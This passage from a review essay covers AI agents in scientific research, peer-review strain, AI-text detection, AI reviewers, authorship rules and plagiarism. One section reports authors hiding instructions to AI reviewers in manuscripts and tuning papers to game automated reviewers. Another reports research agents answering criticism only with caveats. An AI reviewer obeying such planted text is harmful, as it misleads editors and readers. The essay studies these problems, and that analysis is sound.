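Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this by giving an agent the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on an Anthropic model, extra computing power and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's results as they would conference submissions. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

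The agents had done all the engineering without help. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and left more than half of the model budget unspent. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later raised, but the agents only added caveats and carried on with the same unpromising research. This is a problem for designs like Denario's, in which some agents criticise the work of others, because accurate criticism doesn't help much if the agents receiving it don't know how to act on it.

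Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with an OpenAI model and different software, they found nearly all the same failures.

Results like these can go out of date within months. In October King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, reported that AI reviews of articles beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Assessing a finished article takes judgement, though it is a different task from choosing a question or abandoning a failed approach. The finding favours Hosseini, who wants AI to check human work, over those who think people must always do the judging.

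The essay in The Transmitter lists five jobs that remain for scientists and when each might end. For example, people will choose the questions until AI knows better what people want answered, and will validate results until readers trust AI more than they trust other people. The essay compares experimental biologists to the hand-loom weavers of the Industrial Revolution, who prospered when machines made yarn cheap and then lost their trade to the power loom. Biologists may likewise be in great demand shortly before machines can replace them, and the essay's guess at how long that will take is 30 weeks to 30 years.

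Heidari and Mohseni, a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, argue that science would still need people even if AI were already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. This is because one of science's essential aims is for people to understand the world and decide together what to do in it. They derive a two-part test from this argument. Scientists may delegate a task to AI only if their community can still understand, defend and contest the results, and keeps the skills to do so. Accountable people must also decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

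They compare this to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from the voters. The comparison works well for research priorities, which depend on what people value, but not for technical questions such as whether a proof is correct, which don't depend on anyone's authority. For those questions, they argue instead that nobody can tell whether an AI is still reliable in a new area unless some people understand the subject independently.

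Requiring understanding could also delay a cure. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use a treatment that works before anyone can explain it, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. In exceptional emergencies, they would let a democratic decision suspend the requirement for the research itself. They admit that, even with these exceptions, money spent on explaining known results can't be spent on finding new ones.

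A more practical difficulty is that nobody can see whether a researcher really chose a question or just accepted the one an AI had ranked first. The paper is itself an example, since no reader could have known an AI helped with it without the disclosure. According to its statement on AI use, the wording of the two-part test came from suggestions by Anthropic's model Claude, which Heidari adopted with minor changes. This is consistent with the paper's own rules, since both authors answer for it and disclosed the help.

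Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, fear that scientists will become curators of work they did not create, still responsible for it but no longer its intellectual owners. Clune also imagines people as curators, but of scientific wonders. Under a rule that a named person must sign off, a curator could approve whatever the machine produces without exercising any judgement. To prevent this, Heidari and Mohseni propose that examiners, grant panels and reviewers question researchers to test whether they can defend their work without AI. Schaffner and Torgler (2026), in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, add that the questions should also cover what the researcher would do if an assumption changed or a replication failed, because AI can supply a plausible defence of the original result.

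## Can peer review cope with research produced by machines?

Questioning researchers about their work would take up experts' time, and experts already have far more papers to assess than two years ago. The clearest figures come from arXiv, the largest preprint server, and from NeurIPS. arXiv does not peer review submissions, but volunteer moderators look at each one before it goes online and reject careless work. At NeurIPS, several people have to read and score almost every paper.

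### How much of the growth comes from AI?

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016. It received 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to its own account, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions doubled in eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. That October, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

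Submissions to NeurIPS have grown similarly, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). A physics paper, *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (Zhu and Wu, 2026), gives a figure of 30,709 for the main track in 2026. Growth averaged 18% a year from 2020 to 2025, then rose to 42% in 2026.

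None of these counts separates AI's contribution from other causes, but the earlier trend allows a rough estimate. September submissions to arXiv grew by just under 10% a year between 2016 and 2024. At that rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. It received 40,363, and the excess of about 15,700 papers was 39% of that total.

AI tools probably don't account for all of those 15,700, because AI has also become a more popular subject of research. 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, writes that arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years while the other categories roughly doubled. But those other categories include physics, mathematics and economics, so the popularity of AI as a subject is unlikely to explain all of that doubling. The estimate could also be too low, because many researchers were already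 using LLMs by September 2024 and the old trend includes their papers.

A better clue is the sharp rise in submissions per author that Boboris reports at open-access repositories. An influx of new researchers would raise the total but not the number of papers each one submits. This kind of growth is also harder on peer review than growth in the number of researchers, because authors do the reviewing. If the same researchers each write twice as many papers, there are twice as many papers to review but no new reviewers.

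This still does not prove that AI caused the increase. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, surveyed 230 publications and institutional records on AI in research and reviewing. They found observational studies linking LLM use to higher output and more submissions, but they warn that papers being easier to produce does not by itself establish a causal increase. Researchers who took up LLMs early may have been unusually productive anyway.

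Peer review was also under strain before LLMs became common. *Peer Review at Capacity* (Moreno, 2026), by the editor-in-chief of the Journal of Complex Networks, cites an estimate that the number of indexed articles was about 47% higher in 2022 than in 2016. It also cites a study of biomedical journals, which found that 20% of researchers did between 69% and 94% of the reviewing. Moreno thinks science has enough qualified reviewers but that editors keep asking the same ones. When a journal rejects a paper, the reviews usually aren't passed on, and the next journal has to start again. Moreno would let journals share them, which would save work whether or not a machine had written the paper.

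### Has arXiv's limit worked?

arXiv tightened its rules four times in about a year. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. The Decoder notes that this was not formally a new rule, since moderators had only ever accepted such papers at their discretion. In January 2026 arXiv began to require that an established author vouch for each new one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI "slop", according to Gault (2026), a reporter for 404 Media. Wrong references are among the errors for which arXiv holds every author responsible, even if an LLM supplied them. A ban can deter people or stop repeat offenders, but moderators have to catch the first bad paper themselves.

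The broadest measure, which took effect on 1 October, limits each person to two submissions per calendar month, whatever the field, and three papers under consideration at once. Moderators used to set such limits case by case. Rejected papers count towards the two, since moderators have spent time on them too. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a small proportion of authors were sending in many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what it should expect of authors who use AI.

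October's record is weak evidence that the limit failed. Submissions rose by 4.4% over September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is also too short to judge by. The limit was meant to stop a few people from swamping the moderators, so delays and backlogs would be a better test of it than the total. Still, the total suggests that the most prolific submitters either were not behind most of the growth or found a way around the rule.

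The limit is easy to get around because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to everyone named on it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Within the limit, one person can post 24 papers a year and a group of five can post 120. arXiv could close this gap by counting each paper against all its authors, but then a student might be unable to post a first paper because a senior co-author had used up the month's allowance.

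### Can a conference detect AI text?

The chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track tried to exclude papers that AI had written. The track takes papers that argue for a view, usually about the direction of the field. Authors could use AI in their research, but people had to write the paper itself, with AI limited to copy-editing and similar small changes. Authors had to declare how they had used AI, and reviewers had to promise not to write their reviews with it. The chairs argued that a reader of AI-generated text can't tell whether the authors checked it, so reviewers have to do the checking (NeurIPS, 2026).

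To enforce the rule, the chairs used a commercial detector called Pangram. It divides a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those with a probability above 75%. The paper's score is the percentage of passages flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if AI didn't write every word.

The results depended heavily on the size of the window. With the default windows, 42.7% of the submissions scored at least 90%. With windows of about 100 words, only 12.7% did. With smaller windows, a few AI-written sentences are less likely to get a long passage flagged, but more AI text goes undetected. The chairs tested ten papers generated by ChatGPT. All ten scored at least 90% with the default windows, seven with 100-word windows, and none with 50-word windows.

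The chairs chose the 100-word windows and rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of the total, without review. Some of these scored as low as 50%, but their authors had denied using AI or failed to declare it. For another 123 papers, the authors had until 15 June to show from saved drafts that AI had not supplied the substance and that people had checked its edits.

Pangram seems reliable on text that people wrote without help. Audits had put its false-alarm rate below 0.1%, and it scored all 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, below 50%. Writing that mixes human and AI text is harder to judge. The chairs had an LLM alter ten human-written passages in various ways, and Pangram flagged none of the uses they considered permissible. But with only ten passages, the true error rate could still be as high as one in four. Pangram also never flagged a passage in which AI had written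 20% or less of the text.

The rule reduced the reviewers' work by between 18% and 31%, depending on how many of the 123 authors could make their case. It was not much of a deterrent. Authors knew the rule when they submitted, yet the share of papers scoring at least 90% with the default windows rose from 11.9% in 2025 to 42.7%. Over the same year, that share rose from 0.8% to 9.3% in a NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations.

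A more basic limitation is that a detector checks the prose, not the research. An author could comply with the rule by having an AI research agent do all the experiments and then writing up the results by hand. The worst fault in the AI Scientist's successful workshop paper was the overlap between the training and test data, which would have been just as serious if a person had written the paper. But authors who carefully checked an AI-written draft could be excluded. The chairs accept this risk because they see little benefit in AI-written argument. Their case is strongest for position papers, where the written argument is most of the contribution, and weaker for papers whose value lies in their data.

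### How accurate is the Automated Reviewer?

If people can't read all the papers, AI could help review them. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) tried this at its 2026 conference, where an AI system reviewed all 22,977 submissions to the main track. The trial shows that a conference can get an AI review of every paper, even with this many submissions. Judging the quality of those reviews requires other evidence.

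Lu and colleagues tested their Automated Reviewer on papers from past ICLR conferences by comparing its verdicts with the real decisions. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Random guessing would score about 0.5. On papers from 2025, which the underlying model could not have seen in training, the Automated Reviewer scored 0.66. Human reviewers also scored 0.66 in a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently judged the same papers.

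The Automated Reviewer and human reviewers had identical scores, but the Automated Reviewer was more lenient. It accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected and rejected 17% of those it should have accepted, while human reviewers wrongly accepted 17% and wrongly rejected 52%.

This matters because selective conferences reject most submissions. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and 300 of them deserve a place.

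| Reviewer | Deserving papers accepted (of 300) | Weak papers accepted (of 700) | Total accepted | Deserving share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer | 249 | 364 | 613 | 41% |
| People | 144 | 119 | 263 | 55% |

The machine finds far more of the good papers than people do, but more than half of the papers it accepts are weak. It gets 585 of the 1,000 decisions right, compared with 725 for people and 700 for rejecting every paper.

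The Automated Reviewer would be more useful as a first filter. It would reject 387 papers, including 51 good ones, and leave people with 613 to read instead of 1,000. If people then made errors at their usual rates, independently of the machine's, they would accept about 120 good papers and 62 weak ones. Compared with people working alone, the conference would accept 24 fewer good papers and 57 fewer weak ones. But weak papers that get past the machine may well be more likely to get past people too, in which case people would accept more than 62 of them.

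These numbers are also measured against the conference's decision, which can be wrong. In the 2021 experiment, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. So the 52% of good papers that people "wrongly" rejected are papers that other people accepted, and some of them may have deserved rejection. The people and the machine also judged papers from different conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR respectively. The machine's error rates are uncertain by up to ten percentage points either way.

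Lu and colleagues emphasise another measure, the F1 score, on which the Automated Reviewer beat people by 0.67 to 0.49. F1 gives no credit for rejecting a weak paper, so it tends to favour lenient reviewers. Random decisions scored 0.48 on the 2025 papers, almost as much as people scored at NeurIPS. The F1 result is not a good reason to think the Automated Reviewer assesses papers better than people do.

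The Automated Reviewer's leniency also affects the team's claim that The AI Scientist's papers get better with newer models. A lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly, so the upward trend may be real. But this reviewer accepts half of the rejected papers, so human reviewers might not find a paper borderline just because it scores near the borderline. The team also checked the Automated Reviewer against decisions on human-written papers, whose faults may differ from those of machine-written ones.

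### Are AI reviewers' comments any good?

Besides a verdict, a review contains comments that can help authors improve a paper and editors decide on it. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 separate criticisms, which took 469 hours. The criticisms came from human and AI reviews of 82 papers on physics, biology and health, published in Nature and its sister journals, mostly Nature Communications. The AI reviewers were agents running on three leading models of late 2025, and they could open the papers' supplementary files and code.

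The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on the three criteria combined, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Anthropic's and Google's models did about as well as the best human reviewer, and all three models did better than the worst. The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human did, but more of their correct ones were important and well supported. No human reviewer had raised about a quarter of the issues the AI reviewers found.

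Criticisms also overlapped by 21.0% between pairs of AI reviewers, but by only 3.1% between pairs of human reviewers. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second human reviewer does, and when one model misses a fault, the others are more likely to miss it too. This problem may be worse for the Automated Reviewer, because its five reviews all come from the same model.

Kim and colleagues also list 16 weaknesses that the AI reviewers had and human reviewers did not. Three of these explain most of the false criticisms: the models didn't know the customs of a subfield, lost track of material spread over long papers and many files, or overstated minor problems.

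The comparison somewhat favours the machines. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews contained about nine on average, and a reviewer limited to five will tend to leave out the trivial ones. All 82 papers had also been published in good journals, so the results provide little evidence about whether an AI reviewer can recognise a paper with invented data or one that nobody should publish.

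Kim and colleagues conclude that AI should complement human reviewers, not replace them. That seems right for the models they tested, but models have improved since, and King and Worthington's October finding in favour of AI reviews makes it harder to argue that people write better comments. The better reason to keep human reviewers is that AI reviewers lack variety, and even better models could share the same blind spots.

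Scientists may not accept AI verdicts in any case. *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (Alves, Kučinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 2,944 authors from the journal Astronomy & Astrophysics. Most supported using AI for routine tasks such as checking references, figures and plagiarism, but they firmly opposed letting it make decisions. Their main worry about peer review was reviewers' expertise and fairness, not speed. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, and they answered in spring 2025, when AI reviewers were much worse than they are now.

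Moreno would divide the work in nearly the same way. AI would check references, find inconsistencies and match papers to reviewers, and a person would be responsible for every substantive judgement. This would save some time, but the slow part of reviewing is deciding whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which Moreno would leave to people.

### What happens when authors write for the machine?

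AI reviewers look most useful when authors don't tailor their work to them, but authors can do so once they know that an AI will judge it. Wang and colleagues describe an arms race in which conferences automate reviewing because papers have become easier to produce, authors learn what scores well with the automated reviewers, conferences add safeguards, and authors look for ways around those.

Some authors have already hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their public manuscripts. In controlled studies, researchers changed an AI reviewer's judgement without improving the evidence in the paper, and used repeated feedback to tune manuscripts for better assessments. Wang and colleagues found much less direct evidence on how authors respond after a conference introduces safeguards. They warn that testing an AI reviewer on papers written without one in mind can overestimate how well the reviewer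 will work in practice.

A lenient reviewer makes it easier to get a weak paper accepted by submitting several. If someone submits three weak papers and the reviewer judges each independently, the chance that at least one gets in is 89% at the Automated Reviewer's error rate, compared with 43% for human reviewers. An author with a copy of the Automated Reviewer can improve those odds by testing papers privately and submitting only the ones that pass. Authors can exploit human reviewers' habits too, but they can't test 200 drafts on a human reviewer overnight.

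Kim and colleagues released their AI reviewer as a free service so that researchers could get comments before submitting. Conscientious authors will use the comments to fix mistakes, but others may just reword the paper until the objections stop. AI agents may do the same without anyone intending it, much as the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested responded to criticism by adding caveats. The overlap between models makes this worse, because a paper tuned to satisfy one AI reviewer is more likely to satisfy the others.

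This is a strong argument against letting AI decide which papers to accept, but a weaker one against using AI to check the work. Rewording a paper can hide a weak argument, but it can't remove duplicates from a test set or make a reference exist. An AI reviewer that opened the code and ran it might have caught the overlap in The AI Scientist's workshop paper, which human reviewers had no practical way to see. Authors would have to supply their code and data, and some would fake those as well, though faking data that survives a rerun is more work than changing the wording. Before relying on these checks, conferences could pay people to try to get bad papers past them and see how much more work it takes.

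## Who is credited and who answers for errors?

Even careful review by people or machines misses some errors, which come to light only after publication. Journals then expect the authors to explain the data, correct the article or withdraw it. Authorship therefore carries responsibility as well as credit, and publishers refuse to list AI as an author because a model can't take on that responsibility.

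The question became pressing in the winter of 2022–23, when some researchers named ChatGPT as an author of their papers. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes two extreme responses. Some scholars thought AI could be an author if it contributed enough, while Thorp, Science's editor-in-chief, wanted no AI used in preparing manuscripts. Most journals took a middle position and allowed AI use as long as authors disclosed it.

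The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on good practice, ruled out AI authors in 2023 because AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work" (quoted in Levy, 2024, *Responsibility is not required for authorship*). Under the more detailed criteria that Levy lists for medical journals, an author must contribute substantially to the research, help to write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. An AI research agent may do the first two, but it can't do the others in any useful sense, because a journal can't call it to account years later or penalise it for a false answer.

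Manusights, a commercial site for authors, compiled *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026), which covers 49 policies from publishers, societies and journals. As of October, 45 of them ruled out AI authors and the other four didn't address the matter. Disclosure was required by 44 of the policies.

### Which rules cover AI research agents?

The early rules were for tools that help people write. COPE issued its statement in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. The medical editors' disclosure rule, from the same year, lists LLMs, chatbots and image creators as examples.

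*Science* has since relaxed its position. Nair, writing for Enago, recalls that the journal's first policy treated AI-generated text as misconduct, much like manipulating an image. By early 2026, authors could use such text if they noted it in both the methods section and the acknowledgements, according to the University of Göttingen's *AI Transparency Requirements for Journal Submissions*. Nair lists Wiley among the publishers that permit AI but require detailed disclosure. As described, both publishers' rules mainly cover manuscripts, not agents that run experiments.

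Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* lists "AI agents and deep research tools" among the aids that authors may use to summarise literature, find gaps in research and generate ideas. Authors must declare these uses in a separate statement, but they don't have to declare checks of spelling, grammar or punctuation. If they used AI in the research itself, they must describe how in the methods section, in enough detail for others to reproduce the work. Elsevier also advises authors to keep prompts, outputs and logs, because editors may ask for them.

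Nature's parent company, Springer Nature, sorts uses of AI by risk instead of by type of tool. Its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* has three levels. Green covers low-risk help, such as polishing language or removing duplicates from data. Amber covers uses that can influence the science, such as suggesting a method or looking for patterns in data. Authors must verify and disclose these uses. Red covers forbidden uses, which include inventing data, handing responsibility for a paper to AI, and presenting AI-generated hypotheses or conclusions as human work. Authors must describe AI's part in the research in the methods section and add an AI Use Declaration in which they accept full accountability.

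The guidance doesn't name research agents, but its levels apply to them. An author who submitted an unedited paper by The AI Scientist with a full disclosure would not be passing off the machine's ideas as human. The paper would still break Springer Nature's rules, which also forbid AI to determine a paper's conclusions or write entire manuscripts. Elsevier would probably exclude the paper too, since it objects to AI-generated sections to which the author made no real intellectual contribution. Both publishers let an agent do much of the work as long as a person makes the judgments.

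Both publishers revised their rules in the months after Nature's editorial, though neither gives the editorial as a reason. Springer Nature's risk levels appear in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), a summary dated August. The company now also asks authors to declare AI-assisted copy-editing, which an earlier version of its rules, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, had exempted. Elsevier announced its update on 18 August. In *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, Zhang (2026) attributes the update to the spread of AI in everyday academic work and the need to preserve trust in publishing. One of the main changes Zhang describes is that authors may now use AI to help make certain explanatory diagrams, but not to create or alter pictures that serve as evidence, such as microscope images.

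Branas and Levine (2026), in *AI and authorship*, would go further and require people to come up with every research question. Their own lists suggest this rule would be hard to apply, because they let AI generate hypotheses and find gaps in the literature but not generate ideas or "seed" research questions. A scientist who asks a model for gaps and picks one to study has arguably used it both to find a gap, which they allow, and to seed a research question, which they don't.

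### Three duties for the people who use agents

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, an October 2026 review in Frontiers in Genetics, the ethicists Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock argue that the ban on AI authors is not obsolete, even when agents do most of a project. Hosseini also wrote in the Chicago Tribune that science doesn't need autonomous AI.

Resnik and colleagues distinguish between causing something and being to blame for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop has caused the damage, but people would blame the parent, who had a duty to watch the child and could understand that duty. They think an AI agent is like the child because it can cause a false result but doesn't understand moral obligations or feel any motive to meet them. They conclude that an agent can't be an author. They also object to calling it a scientist, because scientists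 belong to a community whose members trust one another to keep to shared values.

They acknowledge that some philosophers set a lower bar for moral agency and would say current systems have some. But journals could reach the same conclusion without settling that dispute. Even a model that understood ethics perfectly would have no job or reputation to lose, and the company that runs it may have retired it by the time someone finds the error.

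A more practical objection is that if an agent does nearly everything, no human may have contributed enough to qualify as an author. Resnik and colleagues reply that people should then do more of the research. They could reproduce an experiment, audit the data or propose another interpretation, though it would be better to involve them from the start. The rule about credit would then also limit how scientists may work, and fully automated papers would be unpublishable on principle.

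Levy makes a different argument against the accountability requirement. In a large medical collaboration, the person who analysed the data may not understand the biology, and often nobody can vouch for the whole paper. Levy says journals could drop the requirement and accept AI authors, enforce it strictly and exclude many human authors as well as AI, or make each author accountable only for their own part.

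The last option fits current practice best and still excludes AI. In a human collaboration, an editor can ask the statistician about the statistics. If an agent did them, the editor has no such person to ask, unless another author learns the analysis well enough to answer.

Resnik and colleagues give that job to the agent's user, who has three duties. The first is oversight, so researchers should treat an agent like a graduate student who will make mistakes and give it critical feedback throughout the project. Second, they must disclose what the agent did, including which system and version they used and whether it designed or ran the experiments. The third duty, accountability, begins after publication, when they must answer questions, share data and code, correct the record, and take the blame if the agent invented data or copied someone's text.

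US federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct against someone who was reckless, even if they didn't intend to deceive. Resnik and colleagues think that using AI for research without reviewing its output is reckless. They admit that such a case would be unprecedented and that regulators would first have to distinguish recklessness from ordinary negligence.

### When nobody has checked every step

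*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) is a test case for these duties. The two Purdue University researchers gave groups of commercially available agents a topic or a whole field, access to literature and software, and an instruction to make correct and useful progress without stopping, but contributed no scientific ideas themselves. Within weeks, the agents had proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments and produced material for 45 papers, mostly on optimisation theory. They had already drafted 22 of the papers.

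Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they have not checked it all. Checking the 53 items at three working days each would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months full time. They consider this an underestimate.

One episode shows the danger of signing too early. The agents built a program to certify answers to 289 standard optimisation problems and reported success on 269. Another agent later found that the checking software had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs and a new run, the number of successes fell to 203. None of the wrongly accepted steps had led to an answer known to be false, but the original certificates did not prove what they were supposed to. The agents found and fixed the problem before any person had looked at the work.

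The two researchers met the duty of disclosure by releasing the agents' unedited output and explaining how much of it they had checked. They can also correct the record when someone reports a mistake, which is part of accountability, but they could not explain every proof from their own understanding. They did not exercise the oversight that Resnik and colleagues describe, and the purpose of the experiment was to see what happens without it.

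It would still be harsh to call them reckless, because they presented the material as largely unchecked. The same files, submitted to journals as 45 ordinary papers, would have been a different matter. The three duties make most sense if they apply to what a researcher claims to have established, not to everything an agent produces. On that reading, nobody may publish results as their own findings faster than they can review them. (arXiv's limit on submissions would slow them down even more, since one person posting two papers a month would need almost two years for 45.)

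Gusev and Bernal Neira would instead label each claim to show whether a computer had checked it formally, agents had reviewed it, experts had audited a sample of similar claims, or a person had read it. They fear that good results will otherwise sit unpublished while their owners look for time to read them. They distrust human sign-off as a general solution because a signature looks the same whether the signer read the work carefully or not at all. They also doubt that many people would want a career checking machines' work. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags*, however, reports a suggestion that research institutions may need to create such jobs, for "AI-validation specialists".

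Readers could use labels to judge how much to trust a claim, which they can't do from an author's name alone. But labels don't determine who must act when a claim turns out to be wrong, and Gusev and Bernal Neira accept that this responsibility must stay with a person or an institution. A label and a contact address may be enough for a bound in optimisation theory, but for a drug dose, a doctor would want to know that someone had understood the analysis and would answer for it.

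### How an idea loses its author

The user of an agent may also have to answer for unintended plagiarism, because an LLM keeps no reliable record of which training documents led to which sentences. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, describes how this can happen. A model restates a published idea in new words. When asked whether the idea is new, it searches and reports that it found nothing. The user then announces a discovery, and the person who had the idea first gets no credit, even though nobody has lied.

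Research systems commonly have an LLM write queries for an academic search engine and then compare the proposal with the papers returned. If the LLM has described an existing method in different terms, the search may miss the paper it came from.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had an LLM disguise the ideas of 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether two models could detect the copying. Given the original paper alongside the proposal, the models detected about 89% of the copies. When they had to find the original through a search engine, one detected 51% and the other 69%. Turnitin, a plagiarism service, and OpenScholar, a specialised search system, detected none in a sample of 36 proposals.

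In Gupta and Pruthi's main study, 13 experts examined 50 documents written by AI and were told to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Gupta and Pruthi counted a document as plagiarized only if its method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, or took a significant part from two or three, and if the earlier papers' authors agreed. Twelve documents (24%) met this standard, including three of ten sample papers from the first version of The AI Scientist. Another was a proposal in which the AI had copied a published method for measuring a model's uncertainty but called its "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Expert reviewers in an earlier study had read that proposal without noticing the copying.

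The true rate could be higher, since the experts had limited time and Gupta and Pruthi could not reach every author. It could also be lower in today's systems, because the study used models from 2024. More importantly, nobody checked human proposals with the same suspicion, so the 24% doesn't show that machines copy more than people do.

More recent evidence suggests that automatic novelty checks are still poor. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), annotators compared 45 machine-generated ideas with earlier abstracts and judged 28 to be new and 17 to have already been done. The study then recorded which ideas various systems' checks would have rejected.

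| Novelty check | New ideas wrongly rejected (of 28) | Old ideas correctly rejected (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, first version | 11 | 11 |
| The AI Scientist, second version | 14 | 10 |
| ResearchAgent | 27 | 17 |
| ClaimNov | 2 | 0 |

The check from the second version of The AI Scientist rejected half of the new ideas and 59% of the old ones, which is little better than chance. ResearchAgent rejected almost every idea, including all the old ones, while ClaimNov accepted most of the new ideas but also all the old ones. The exact figures don't mean much, because the sample is small, only one annotator judged each idea, and experts often disagree about novelty. But a researcher who relies on one of these checks has little assurance that an idea is original.

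A proposal can cite an earlier paper and still present that paper's contribution as its own. *RINI* (2026) addresses this with a method that compares each claimed contribution with the earlier work and rewrites the ones that claim too much.

Resnik and colleagues would hold the user responsible for an agent's plagiarism. That is fair if the user never looked for earlier work, but less fair if the user searched carefully and the source was well disguised. In that case, it would be more useful to insist that authors add the missing credit promptly once someone points it out. Mossel also wants AI companies to make their training data public and searchable, so that anyone could look for the original. No major commercial model meets that condition, and a reworded idea could be hard to find even with access to the data.

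*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* describes a longer-term harm. Scientists have never cited everything they borrow, but readers could usually trace where an idea came from, and much of the reward for original work depends on that. If AI makes ideas harder to trace, researchers have less reason to look for new ones and more reason to recombine old ones.

### Records that others can inspect

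A sentence saying that the authors used an LLM doesn't help anyone trace an idea or an error. Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) propose in *Inspectable AI for Science* that authors package with each paper the model's name, version and settings, the prompts and outputs, and a record of what people changed. A one-page "inspection card" would summarise the package for readers. In their demonstration, a small open model organised their own reading notes into a literature review, and they checked every claim and reference.

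Some of this material is confidential, so Binkyte and colleagues replace private transcripts with hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. An author can publish the hash now, show the transcript to an investigator later, and prove that it is the same file. But a hash can't prove that the file is complete. An author could hold the decisive conversation with another model and leave it out. Rerunning the prompts won't reliably expose the omission, since models can give different answers to the same prompt and companies keep updating them.

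Mossel wants the full log to include failed attempts. These matter for work like The AI Scientist's successful workshop paper, which readers see differently once they know that people chose it from 24 drafts.

Agents could check some of the record automatically. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit that compared an AI-written report with its code, settings, data and cited files and found no substantive mismatch. This kind of audit can catch invented numbers and references, but it can't show whether the experiment made sense, because a report can describe faulty code accurately. It could have missed the flawed test set in The AI Scientist's workshop paper, for example.

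Other proposals would make credit more precise without calling the AI an author. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* distinguishes four levels of contribution: tool, assistant, collaborator and autonomous discoverer. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each agent a permanent identifier, like the ones researchers have. Anyone who found a recurring error could then look up the other papers the agent had worked on. Since developers keep changing their systems, someone would have to decide when an updated agent counts as a new one.

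How hard it is to keep such records depends on how a scientist works. An agent can log its own prompts, code and results, so saving them takes little effort, though someone must remove confidential material. A scientist who asks several chatbots for help over a year would have far more trouble reconstructing what each one contributed. Editors and reviewers would also need time to read the records. Elsevier's approach avoids most of that work because authors keep the evidence and editors ask for it only when they have a reason.

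### The price of being honest

Few authors even disclose that they used AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a finding that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts do so. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that journals' policies have not produced reliable disclosure or curbed AI-assisted writing.

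Authors have a good reason not to disclose that they used AI. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a set of 13 experiments in which people who admitted using AI were trusted less than those who kept quiet about it. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, readers who learn that AI helped with a manuscript rate its quality 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale.

If papers written with AI contain more mistakes on average, readers may be right to mark them down until someone has checked them. But authors who hide their use of AI keep readers' trust, so only honest authors lose it. A detailed record might restore some of that trust by letting readers check the work themselves, but Binkyte and colleagues have only proposed their system and have not tested its effect on readers.

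Gusev and Bernal Neira would judge results by whether they are correct, new and useful, and would give up on policing human contributions because a person can always rewrite a machine's output. This works for a formal proof, which a reader can check directly, but less well for a clinical data set, where the reader has to rely on the authors' account of how they collected and analysed the data.

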